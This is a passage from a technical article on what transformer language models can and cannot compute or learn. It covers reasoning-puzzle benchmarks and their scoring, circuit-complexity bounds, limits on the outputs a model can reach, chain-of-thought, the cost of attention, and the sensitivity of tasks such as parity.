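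So the paper provides no evidence about a limit of the architecture. To find one, you would need models whose configured maximum length is well above the length of the test and enough memory to run them, and you would look for answers that get worse rather than for error messages. Stating lengths in words or characters also helps, because 2,048 tokens is a different amount of text for different models. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one model's tokenizer and nine in another's.

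### Four puzzles and an output limit

Models also have a maximum output length, which was central to the best-known dispute about what reasoning models can do. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), by a team at Apple, tested models on puzzles instead of mathematics benchmarks. The team chose puzzles because models may have seen the benchmark questions in training, and because researchers can enlarge a puzzle step by step without changing its rules.

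In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $N$ disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, or 255 for eight disks. In Checker Jumping, $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes $(N+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, $N$ actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks to match a goal.

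Shojaee and colleagues ran 25 samples per model at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens of output. A simulator checked the moves, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. They mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without written reasoning, and two DeepSeek models, R1 (which writes out its reasoning) and V3 (which doesn't). The versions without written reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, but written reasoning helped on medium-sized ones. Every model's accuracy fell to around zero once the puzzles were large enough. This happened at about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, four checkers of each colour in the checkers puzzle, and only three pairs (11 moves) in River Crossing.

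Two findings suggested that the collapse was due to more than a lack of practice. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. And when the prompt contained the complete algorithm and the models only had to carry it out, they collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

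Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he credits mostly to the model Claude Opus. He noted that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the Apple team had included such cases and scored the models as failing them. The Blocks World prompt required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any valid one, but the simulator checked only validity. Lawsen also objected to the output limit because, at about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, which exceeds the limit. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

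The River Crossing objection is correct. The objection about output length is weaker, because eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens for the final list of moves, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the output limit. Writing a program is also a different task from listing the moves. Many textbooks contain programs for the Tower of Hanoi, and once a model has written one, the computer works out all the moves.

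The Apple team then dropped the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also reported that the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. An output limit can't explain an illegal move that early.

Lawsen's fallback argument was that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have, and this does happen. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on towers of up to 12 disks, all of which fit within the models' limits. In 73.4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek-R1's, the model abandoned the puzzle and wrote that it was too long to finish. Both models were in Apple's study. The share was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

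Igbinedion and colleagues also trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions without such remarks. On puzzles with seven disks, the rate of these remarks fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more puzzle out of 30. The model did stop early, but after this was reduced by almost half, it still failed nearly as often.

### What was left of the finding

In the follow-up *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks, mostly by repeating legal moves back and forth without end.

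*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 on the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time, while software tracked the disks and blocked illegal moves. Both models' accuracy collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution, and they often got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the results count against the idea that the models failed because they lacked room to write out the solution.

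On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat. The solution is simple because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, repeating the same two trips nearly a hundred times. The model had the most trouble with four and five pairs in a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work. The number of pairs was therefore a bad measure of this puzzle's difficulty.

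That leaves the Tower of Hanoi, where the models failed even with the algorithm in the prompt. Their sudden drop in success as disks are added doesn't by itself show that they lose some ability, because the number of moves roughly doubles with every disk. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, completes seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% and twelve disks 2%. Utsho and colleagues, who also saw abrupt drops when they ran nine puzzles on models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, started from the hypothesis that genuine algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually and pattern matching would collapse. But success can collapse even when the solver's accuracy on each move stays the same.

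Raju and Netrapalli tested this idea more carefully. They gave three models a ten-disk tower, with scrambled labels so that a memorized solution wouldn't help, and a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. The disk for move $n$ is given by the position of the last 1 in $n$ written in binary, counting from the right. Move 12 is 1100, whose last 1 is in the third place, so the third-smallest disk moves. They asked only for the first $c$ moves and varied $c$. Accuracy fell with length, as it had in Apple's tests, although the models didn't need to plan.

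Independent errors did not fit their data well. They assume instead that small errors in attention build up along the text until they tip the output to a wrong token. In the simplest version of their formula, with two directions in which errors can push the output and a noise rate $r$, the accuracy is

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

With $r = 0.0001$, that is 98% for 50 steps, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. The general formula has two adjustable numbers and fits most of the eight tasks closely. This supports the idea that errors accumulate but doesn't prove it, since a flexible curve can fit many kinds of decline, and a version with a different exponent fitted about as well. The formula failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because the model used different methods at different lengths.

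If the errors are small and random, checking each step should remove them. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) checked each step and completed more than a million steps of the puzzle without a mistake. It uses a separate model call for each step, discards answers that show signs of trouble, and collects votes until one answer leads by a fixed margin. If a single answer is right 99% of the time and all the wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of four votes cuts the error rate to about one in 96 million. At that rate, the system would finish a million moves without a mistake about 99% of the time. Voting can't fix a mistake that the model makes every time, as the loops in Su and colleagues' experiment seem to be, so the success also depended on giving the model steps it usually gets right.

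*The Illusion of Thinking* still supports a narrower claim than its title suggests, which is that the reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred dependent moves without outside checking, even when they knew the method. This is a real weakness in reliability, but it is not evidence of a barrier to reasoning. None of these tests shows whether the error rate per step comes from the architecture or would fall with model size and training.

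### Wording

The wording of a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Raju and Netrapalli had models multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers, a task similar to one that Dziri's team had seen GPT-4 fail. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn each number into a polynomial, so that 7,869 becomes $7x^3 + 8x^2 + 6x + 9$, multiply the polynomials, and convert the result back. With this prompt, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the plain one. The polynomial puts a label for each digit's place next to the digit, which may make it easier for attention to match the right digits.

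This prompt also suggests a method, so it does a little of the work. But the model still does all of the arithmetic, and the weights are the same. A claim that a model cannot do a task should therefore rest on several wordings, and preferably on the best score among them. (Adding meaningless filler tokens or repeating the question can also raise scores, which a later section takes up along with the effects of size.)

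### Scoring

On a multiple-choice test, some answers are right by luck. Normalized accuracy corrects for this. If $a$ is the share of correct answers and $b$ is the share that guessing would get right, it is

$$\frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

Accuracy corrected for chance is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect score. With three options, guessing gets a third right, so a model with 50% accuracy scores $(0.50 - 0.33)/(1 - 0.33)$, or 25%. A negative score means the model does worse than guessing, usually because the question is misleading or the answer key is wrong.

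The correction can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a model gets 50% on a test with three options and 44% on a harder version with ten. The raw score falls, but the normalized score rises from 25% to 38%. The result also depends on the choice of $b$. If "yes" is the right answer to 60% of the yes-or-no questions, a model that always answers "yes" gets a normalized score of 20% when $b$ is one half. It is safer to set $b$ to the score of the best constant answer.

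For a list of 255 moves, guessing gets practically nothing right, so correcting for it changes nothing. The important choice is whether one wrong move makes the whole answer count as wrong. Also reporting the position of the first error, as Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did, is much more informative. They left answers in the wrong format out of the analysis, while other tests count them as failures, and the two practices can give quite different scores for the same model.

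### A checklist

Before blaming the architecture, the scale or the training, you can make these changes one at a time, with the weights fixed.

| Possible cause | What to change | Sign that this was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Put spaces between letters, or commas between groups of three digits | Accuracy jumps, or depends on where the text splits into tokens |
| Number format | Run the same weights uncompressed, in a 32-bit format | Only the compressed copy fails |
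| Maximum input length | Compare the input with the model's configured length, and use a machine with more memory | An error message, or total failure just past a round number such as 512 |
| Output limit | Raise the limit, or ask for the answer in parts | Answers break off, or contain remarks about being too long |
| Wording | Ask the same thing in several ways | Scores differ widely between wordings |
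| Scoring | Solve every question with a program, correct for chance, and read some of the failed answers | Impossible questions, right answers marked wrong, or raw scores close to chance |

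## Checking whether one pass through the network can compute the answer

Some failures remain after every change on that checklist. For these, there may be no weights that produce the right answer in one forward pass. Showing this requires a proof, because experiments only test the weights that training happened to find.

### Fixed network, growing input

Such a proof starts with a network of fixed size and a task defined for inputs of every length, such as deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s than 0s. The theorist asks whether one setting of the weights gives the right answer for every string of every length $n$. The question covers all lengths because a large enough network could store the answers for any single length, such as the roughly one million strings of 20 symbols. No fixed network can store the answers for all lengths, so it needs a general method.

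You can show that a network can compute the answer in one pass by writing down weights that do it, but showing that it can't requires ruling out every possible setting of the weights. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the same obstacle in P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Proving that the answer is no would require showing that every efficient algorithm, including every setting of a neural network's weights, fails on certain problems.

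For the transformer, theorists have a way around this. They replace the network with a simpler device that can do everything the network can, and then prove what the device cannot do. The usual device is a Boolean circuit, a set of gates that each take in bits and output one bit. Its depth is the longest path from input to output, and its size is the number of gates. Three classes of problems come up again and again:

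- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. The size may grow like a fixed power of $n$, and an AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs.
- TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a set value.
- NC1 allows the depth to grow in proportion to $\log n$, but each gate has at most two inputs.

TC0 contains everything in AC0, and NC1 contains everything in TC0.

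A single threshold gate can compute majority, which is whether more than half of the symbols are 1s. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd, takes more gates. Let gate $T_k$ output 1 if the string has at least $k$ ones. The string has exactly $k$ ones if $T_k$ is on and $T_{k+1}$ is off, and the number of ones is odd if this holds for some odd $k$. For 1011, $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ are on and $T_4$ is off, so the string has three ones, an odd number. The circuit needs about $2n$ gates for a string of length $n$, but its depth stays the same at any length. In the early 1980s, Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved that parity is not in AC0. Majority isn't in AC0 either.

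Attention computes sums and divides by the total of the weights, and threshold circuits can do both in constant depth. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore simulate each transformer layer, and also any fixed number of layers. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved in 2022 that TC0 circuits, which are threshold circuits of this kind, can simulate transformers with a simplified form of attention, and later work extended this to the usual form. The proof assumes that the network's numbers have about $\log n$ bits of precision.

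So every fixed-depth transformer of this kind, however it is trained, fails at a task outside TC0 once the input is long enough. But being in TC0 doesn't guarantee that such a transformer can solve a task, because the circuit that solves it may not correspond to any transformer.

### Assumptions that change the verdict

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, used 19 tasks to compare seven theories of what transformers can do. One is about learnability. The other six are about expressivity, and they conflict even on majority and parity.

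| Theory | Model of the network | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Causal mask, each head looks at one position | Hard | Hard |
| AC0 | No mask, each head looks at one position | Hard | Hard |
| TC0 | No mask, ordinary attention | Easy | Easy |
| C-RASP | Causal mask, heads only take plain averages | Easy | Hard |
| MPC | Machines that exchange messages in rounds | Easy | Easy |
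| BAPO | Limited information passes from earlier to later text | Hard | Easy |

"Easy" here means that the theory's model can solve the task at every length with fixed resources.

The first two theories assume hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on one position. Such a head can detect whether a 1 occurs, but it cannot measure the share of 1s. Ordinary attention can measure that share by averaging, so majority becomes easy in TC0. Hard-attention transformers with a causal mask recognize exactly the star-free languages, a class that includes conditions on the order of events in a string but not periodic counting. Without the mask, the known limit is the larger class AC0.

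Whether a head can compute majority by averaging also depends on numerical precision. The head has to distinguish neighbouring shares of 1s, as in the earlier example of 600 and 601 ones in a 16-bit format. This takes about $\log_2 n$ binary digits, which is 10 for a thousand symbols and 20 for a million. If the number of digits stays fixed while $n$ grows, ordinary attention is again limited to AC0, as London and Kanade proved in 2025, and so cannot compute majority. But a 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, enough in principle for strings of up to about 16 million symbols, so this limit matters little at the input lengths people use.

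C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs a compiler can turn into transformers. Information moves between positions in only one way, by counting how many positions so far satisfy a condition $B$:

$$C(i) = \#\{\, j \le i : B(j) \,\}$$

A short C-RASP program can compute majority by counting the 1s and the 0s and comparing the two counts. C-RASP can't compute parity because it has no way to test whether a count is even. It also can't do content-based lookup, which matches a query to a key. Altabaa and colleagues constructed lookup tasks of size $m$ for which a C-RASP program needs a size of at least about $2^m/m$, while a single ordinary attention head needs a width of only about $m$. At $m = 30$, ignoring constant factors, the program size is at least about 36 million and the head width is about 30.

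A "hard" rating under C-RASP therefore doesn't rule out a transformer, and for parity people have written down weights that work. An "easy" rating comes with a transformer that does the task. Under TC0, a "hard" rating rules out a transformer with ordinary attention, but an "easy" rating doesn't show that one exists. Of the 19 tasks, 17 are easy under TC0. The other two involve deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of links, and they are rated hard only by assuming an unproved conjecture. So TC0 gives no unconditional proof that any of the 19 tasks is impossible for ordinary attention.

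BAPO measures how much information has to cross from earlier text to later text. Wherever the input is cut, the later part may use a summary of the earlier part that has a fixed number of bits, plus a fixed number of earlier tokens that it picks out. Parity needs a one-bit summary, but majority needs a running count, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so majority is hard under BAPO. No theorem links BAPO to transformers, and a 20-bit count is very little for a vector with thousands of numbers.

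### A chain of shuffles

A long chain of dependent steps is a more serious candidate for a task that one pass cannot do. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then shuffles the cups $n$ times. To find the overall effect, you can combine the first shuffle with the second, the result with the third, and so on. That takes $n - 1$ steps, and each step after the first needs the previous result.

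But how you group the shuffles doesn't matter. Write a shuffle as a list of the places to which the five cups move. The list (2, 1, 3, 4, 5) swaps the first two cups, and (5, 1, 2, 3, 4) moves the first cup to the end and the others up one place. Doing the first and then the second gives (1, 5, 2, 3, 4). For example, the second cup moves to place 1 and from there to place 5. You can work this out without knowing the earlier shuffles, so you can combine all neighbouring pairs at the same time. With 1,024 shuffles, the first round leaves 512, the second 256, and the tenth leaves one, whereas the sequential method takes 1,023 steps. Combining neighbouring pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds for $n$ shuffles.

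Attention suits this method well. In the first round, every second position attends to the position one place back. In the second, every fourth position attends to the position two places back, and so on. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2025 that transformers whose depth grows in proportion to $\log n$ can recognize every regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize by reading each string once. For such a machine, each symbol acts as a table that gives the new state for every old one, and these tables combine in pairs as shuffles do.

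Combining a million shuffles takes 20 rounds. If each round took two layers, 40 layers would be enough, and Kimi K3 has 93. A real network could therefore handle every length that anyone will type, even if a proof shows that no fixed depth handles every length. For chains of this kind, the practical question is whether a network learns the tree method in training.

The shortcut works because the tables are small. A program with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion possible states, and a table for the combined effect of two of its steps could need a billion entries. Theorists suspect, but have not proved, that some long computations have no fast parallel method. For such computations, the network runs out of layers, as Mozer and colleagues describe.

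The massively parallel computation (MPC) model gives a more optimistic estimate for the shuffles. It spreads the input over many machines, each with much less memory than the whole input needs. In each round, every machine does any amount of computation and then exchanges a limited amount of data with the others. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky showed in 2024 that the number of rounds corresponds, up to a constant factor, to the number of transformer layers. If each machine can hold 32 shuffles, 32 machines can combine 1,024 shuffles in two rounds. Each machine combines 32 shuffles in the first round, and one machine combines the 32 results in the second. Machines that hold 1,000 shuffles each can combine a million in two rounds.

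But the machines' memory grows with the input. The corresponding network has longer vectors for longer inputs and a feed-forward part with unlimited computing power. If the vector length, or width, can grow freely, the network can gather the entire input at one position and let the feed-forward part do the remaining computation, which makes almost every task easy. A claim that a transformer can solve a task therefore needs a limit on the width.

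### TC0 versus NC1

With up to four cups, the shuffling problem is in TC0. With five, it is as hard as any problem in NC1, by a theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s. So if TC0 and NC1 are different classes, fixed-depth transformers cannot solve the five-cup version at every length. Most theorists expect that the classes are different, but the *TC0 wires* entry in a catalogue of open problems listed the question as unresolved on 10 August 2026.

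The known results are far from a proof. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks showed in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth $d$ needs at least roughly

$$n^{\,1 + c^{-d}}, \qquad c \approx 2.41$$

wires (connections between gates) to compute parity. For a million symbols, this is about 2.7 million wires at depth 3 and only about 1.002 million at depth 10, barely more than one wire per symbol. To separate the classes, someone has to show that some problem in NC1 needs more than any fixed power of $n$. Surprisingly, a slightly better bound would do. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that if a bound of the same shape holds for every $c$ above 1, for one of the hardest problems in NC1, then TC0 and NC1 differ. A general obstacle called the natural-proofs barrier blocks the most common kind of argument for stronger bounds.

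As far as published results show, it was still unknown in early December 2026 whether TC0 equals NC1, but open questions in this field haven't been staying open for long. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about computing polynomials using only addition and multiplication. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the year's most important result in computational complexity, but wrote that it gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1. If someone proved those two classes equal, the best-known reason for thinking that one pass cannot handle the five cups would no longer hold.

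### Outputs that no prompt can produce

Another kind of proof asks which texts a model can output at all. At the ICML conference in 2026, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, answered this by counting. Suppose the prompt consists of $m$ vectors of $d$ numbers each. Every number lies between $-r$ and $r$, and the network cannot tell apart numbers closer together than $\varepsilon$. The number of prompts that the network can distinguish, and so the number of different outputs it can give, is then at most

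$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, there are $|V|^n$ texts of length $n$. Some of them must be out of reach as soon as

$$n > \frac{d \,\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln |V|}\; m$$

For example, if $d = 1{,}000$, $2r/\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the factor in front of $m$ is about 600. With one prompt vector, some texts longer than about 600 tokens must therefore be unreachable, and with two vectors, some longer than about 1,200. Past these lengths, the upper limit on the reachable share of texts falls by a factor of 100,000 with each extra token. The formula doesn't guarantee that every shorter text is reachable.

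Meyer and colleagues tested the prediction with a method called cramming, which freezes a model's weights and uses gradient descent to search for $m$ prompt vectors that make the model output a given text exactly. The vectors need not match any real tokens. They tested one to five vectors, with 20 texts per setting. Success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that they show in detail, the length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to $m$. The search could reproduce longer passages from books than sequences of random tokens, probably because ordinary text is more predictable. Across the seven models they compared, the formula overestimated the measured slope by a factor of 8 to 20. Accounting for which parts of the vector space the models use and how unevenly tokens divide it reduced the factor to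 5 to 11.

This is good evidence for the formula. Meyer and colleagues also use their theory to explain why models fail to copy long strings, and here the argument is weaker. The formula above does not forbid copying, because a prompt that contains the text is as long as the text, and the limit for a prompt of $m$ vectors lies far above $m$ tokens. They therefore prove a second theorem, which covers prompts of any length. It assumes that the network cannot tell apart two prompts whose vectors are distributed in nearly the same way, and Meyer and colleagues themselves call this assumption non-trivial. In that theorem, the critical length is proportional to

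$$\left(1 + \frac{4r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

With the illustrative numbers above, this has more than 3,300 digits, so no real string comes anywhere near it.

In the copying experiment, models trained on random strings of up to 50 tokens were tested on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and fell abruptly beyond a length that differed from model to model. Failure to generalize beyond the training lengths seems a more likely explanation than a length limit that takes thousands of digits to write.

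"Cannot produce" here means that no prompt makes the text the model's top choice at every step. If the software picks tokens at random, a model can still produce such a text, but never with a probability above 50%. Meyer and colleagues note that their bounds apply to any architecture with finite precision and bounded internal numbers, so a change of design would not remove this limit.

### What written reasoning adds

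The theorems about circuits concern a single pass, but a model that writes intermediate steps runs a new pass for every token. In the cups example, it can write down the ball's position after each shuffle, so each pass only has to read one position, look up one shuffle and write the next position. A fixed number of layers is enough for any number of shuffles, whether or not TC0 equals NC1.

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved in 2019 that transformers with unlimited intermediate tokens are Turing-complete, meaning they can compute anything a general-purpose computer can. In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what transformers can compute with fewer tokens. For an input of length $n$, about $\log n$ intermediate tokens add little to what a single pass can do. A number proportional to $n$ is enough to recognize every regular language, and a number polynomial in $n$ is enough to solve every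 problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Other theorists, including Bavandpour and colleagues in 2025 and Tomlinson and colleagues in 2026, have proved lower bounds on how many steps a model must write to solve particular problems. As a rough illustration, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6 bits, so a model needs at least 61 tokens to write down a state of 1,000 bits. If a chain of 10,000 steps has no shortcut and each layer can advance it by at most one step, a network with 100 layers needs at least 100 passes.

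So for a model that may write enough, expressivity is almost never the reason for a failure. What remains is the cost. The text takes time to produce and fills up the input window, and each written step can go wrong. (Mozer and colleagues also consider written text a poor substitute for a state that persists inside the network, which is a separate argument.)

### Errors along the chain

The probability that a chain of reasoning is entirely correct is a product. If $x$ is the question, $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ are the steps and $y$ is the answer, then

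$$p(r_1, \ldots, r_n, y \mid x) = p(r_1 \mid x)\; p(r_2 \mid x, r_1) \cdots p(y \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_n)$$

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, studied what goes wrong as the number of reasoning steps, or hops, grows. They tested four open models, which wrote out their reasoning, on seven kinds of task, including multiplication, counting objects, and a version of parity in everyday language with 10 to 50 actions. Adding hops did not change the method for solving each task, and the inputs stayed fairly short.

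Accuracy dropped sharply with more hops. For each task, one or two kinds of error accounted for most failures, and these became more common in longer chains while the rest barely changed. In the parity task with 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. This fits Raju and Netrapalli's finding that a fixed, independent chance of error per step does not describe long chains well.

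Li and colleagues then looked inside the models at the tokens where these errors occurred. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 784 attention heads, six of the ten heads that contributed most to writing the answer were the same whether the answer was right or wrong. The difference arose earlier, where some heads strengthened a wrong candidate and weakened the right one. Setting one such head's output to zero often restored the right token. Adding a small network to choose which head to switch off raised Qwen's average accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. When Li and colleagues told the system exactly where the errors were, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%.

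An error that disappears when one head is switched off can't come from a lack of expressivity, because the transformer with that head switched off still has the same design and gets the step right. But different steps need different heads switched off, so the experiment doesn't show that training could find one set of weights that gets every step right.

The benchmark *LongCoT* tests much longer chains. Its 2,500 expert-written problems cover chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and a verifiable answer, but solving it requires many interdependent steps that take tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens. *LongCoT* uses steps that leading models can manage one at a time, so that failures would come from the length and the planning. At its release, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so these scores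 describe an earlier generation of models.

As with the Tower of Hanoi, a model can score low even when each step is very reliable. With 99.8% accuracy on each of 1,000 independent steps, it would get every step right only about 14% of the time. A low score on *LongCoT* therefore doesn't show whether a model plans badly or plans well but makes an error about once every 500 steps. To tell which, you need to know where the first error occurs.

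### The quadratic cost of attention

Some limits concern running time rather than correctness. Exact attention compares each token with itself and every earlier one, so $n$ tokens take $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons, or about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. Several proofs show that no algorithm can do much better if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true.

SETH is about $k$-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most $k$ of them. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ attempts. According to SETH, for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in time $2^{(1-\epsilon)n}$, so no single $\epsilon$ works for every $k$.

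SETH is linked to attention through the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether any two of $n$ lists of 0s and 1s never have a 1 in the same place. If the lists are used as both queries and keys, a pair has this property exactly when its score is zero. An algorithm that computed attention over all pairs in much less than $n^2$ time could detect such a pair. This fast solution to orthogonal vectors would in turn give an algorithm for $k$-SAT that contradicts SETH. So if SETH is true, exact attention needs roughly quadratic time.

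SETH is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves $k$-SAT, for every fixed $k$, in a time that grows as

$$2^{\,O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

apart from a factor that is a fixed power of the input's size. For large $n$, the exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of $n$, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The proofs about attention have therefore lost their premise.

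This does not produce a faster way to compute attention, because the proofs turn a fast attention algorithm into a fast algorithm for $k$-SAT and do not work in the other direction. Fortnow makes the general point that consequences of SETH can be true even if SETH is false. A fast algorithm for exact attention would still yield one for orthogonal vectors. Quadratic time may be necessary for that problem for some other reason, but researchers can no longer cite SETH to show that it is.

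Two related conjectures were disproved in the same month, both by small margins. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of whether three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero, which many researchers had believed to need about $n^2$ steps. Anthropic found an algorithm that takes about $n^{1.9992}$, Bill Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). For a million numbers, that saves about 1%, before counting any extra overhead. The other concerned shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. Fortnow expects, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version of the new $k$-SAT algorithm will beat the solvers people already use. If a faster algorithm for exact attention were similarly limited, it would change the theorem without reducing the bill for computing power.

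Designers can already avoid the quadratic cost by computing something other than exact attention. Kimi K3's linear attention and sparse attention are examples, and their costs grow much more slowly with length. The lower bounds for exact attention didn't apply to these designs even before SETH was refuted.

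## Checking whether training finds the solution

Training changes the weights in small steps, so it usually needs a series of small improvements that leads to the solution, and some tasks have none. For example, a network learning the parity of eight random symbols would still be right only half the time if it combined seven of them correctly, which is no better than using none. This is because the answer also depends on the eighth symbol. For majority, each additional symbol makes the guess slightly more accurate, so training can improve the network gradually.

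Two checks help distinguish a training failure from a lack of expressivity. The first is to measure accuracy on the training examples. If a network is large enough to store every answer but still gets training examples wrong, the problem is in the training. The second is to train the same network with some help, such as intermediate results as extra targets, and then test it without the help. If it succeeds, weights that solve the task at that length exist, and ordinary training did not find them.

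### Average sensitivity

The best-known attempt to predict which tasks are hard to learn uses a quantity called average sensitivity. Take a string, flip one symbol at a time, and count the flips that change the right answer. Average sensitivity is the mean of this count over all strings of length $n$:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} \#\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{(i)}) \,\}$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the string $x$ with symbol $i$ flipped. Every flip changes the parity, so with three symbols the average for parity is 3. For majority, the strings 000 and 111 count 0 because no single flip changes the majority. Each of the other six strings has two matching symbols, and flipping either one changes the majority, so these strings count 2 each. The average is $(6 \times 2)/8 = 1.5$. The gap widens with length. At 101 symbols, parity has an average sensitivity of 101 and majority one of about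 8.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) connects this quantity to the shape of the error. If each possible setting of the weights is a point in a landscape and the error is its height, training moves downhill. A solution in a wide valley still works after a small change to the weights, unlike one in a narrow pit.

Hahn and Rofin's argument starts from the averaging in attention. On most long strings, flipping one symbol out of a thousand changes a head's output by only about a thousandth. Parity requires the opposite answer after any such flip, so the network has to magnify this difference. It can do so with large weights or with layer normalization, which enlarges small differences by rescaling each position's vector to a standard size. But strong magnification also enlarges the effect of small changes in the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that for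 parity, on long enough inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights shifts the output about as much as replacing every answer with "undecided" would. They conclude that transformers that compute parity are isolated points, surrounded by networks that compute something else. The theorem gives no such bound for majority, because majority's sensitivity grows only like $\sqrt{n}$.

The theorem applies to very long inputs and networks without a causal mask, and it describes the loss landscape rather than the path training takes through it. The experiments still fit it well. When Hahn and Rofin trained networks on strings of 4 to 30 symbols, the pits for parity grew steeper with length, while those for majority were orders of magnitude shallower. In 39 successful runs on parity at length 25, the error dropped to zero just as the steepness jumped. They discarded failed runs, so the results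 don't show how often training succeeds, but they do show that it can find such a pit.

Having the network write out intermediate steps removes the problem. If it writes the running parity after every symbol, the sensitivity of each step stays constant however long the string is. The measured steepness stayed low even at about 300 symbols.

### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Altabaa and colleagues tested this theory in October 2026 alongside the six theories of expressivity from the previous section. Their 19 tasks include majority, parity, finding paths in networks of links, reading the symbol at a given position, adding binary numbers, and keeping track of nested brackets. In the repeated look-up task, the model takes the last symbol, finds its most recent earlier occurrence and moves to the symbol right after it. In the string "d a c d b c", the first hop goes from the final c to d, and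 the second goes from that d to a.

They ran three experiments, and a task counted as solved at a given size if normalized accuracy reached 90%.

In the first, they trained small transformers from scratch, with 4 layers, vectors of length 256 and 4 attention heads, and tested them on new inputs of the same size. Input sizes ranged from 8 to 256, and training sets from 256 to 65,536 examples. Five training set sizes with five random starts each gave a task 25 runs at every input size, and only one had to succeed.

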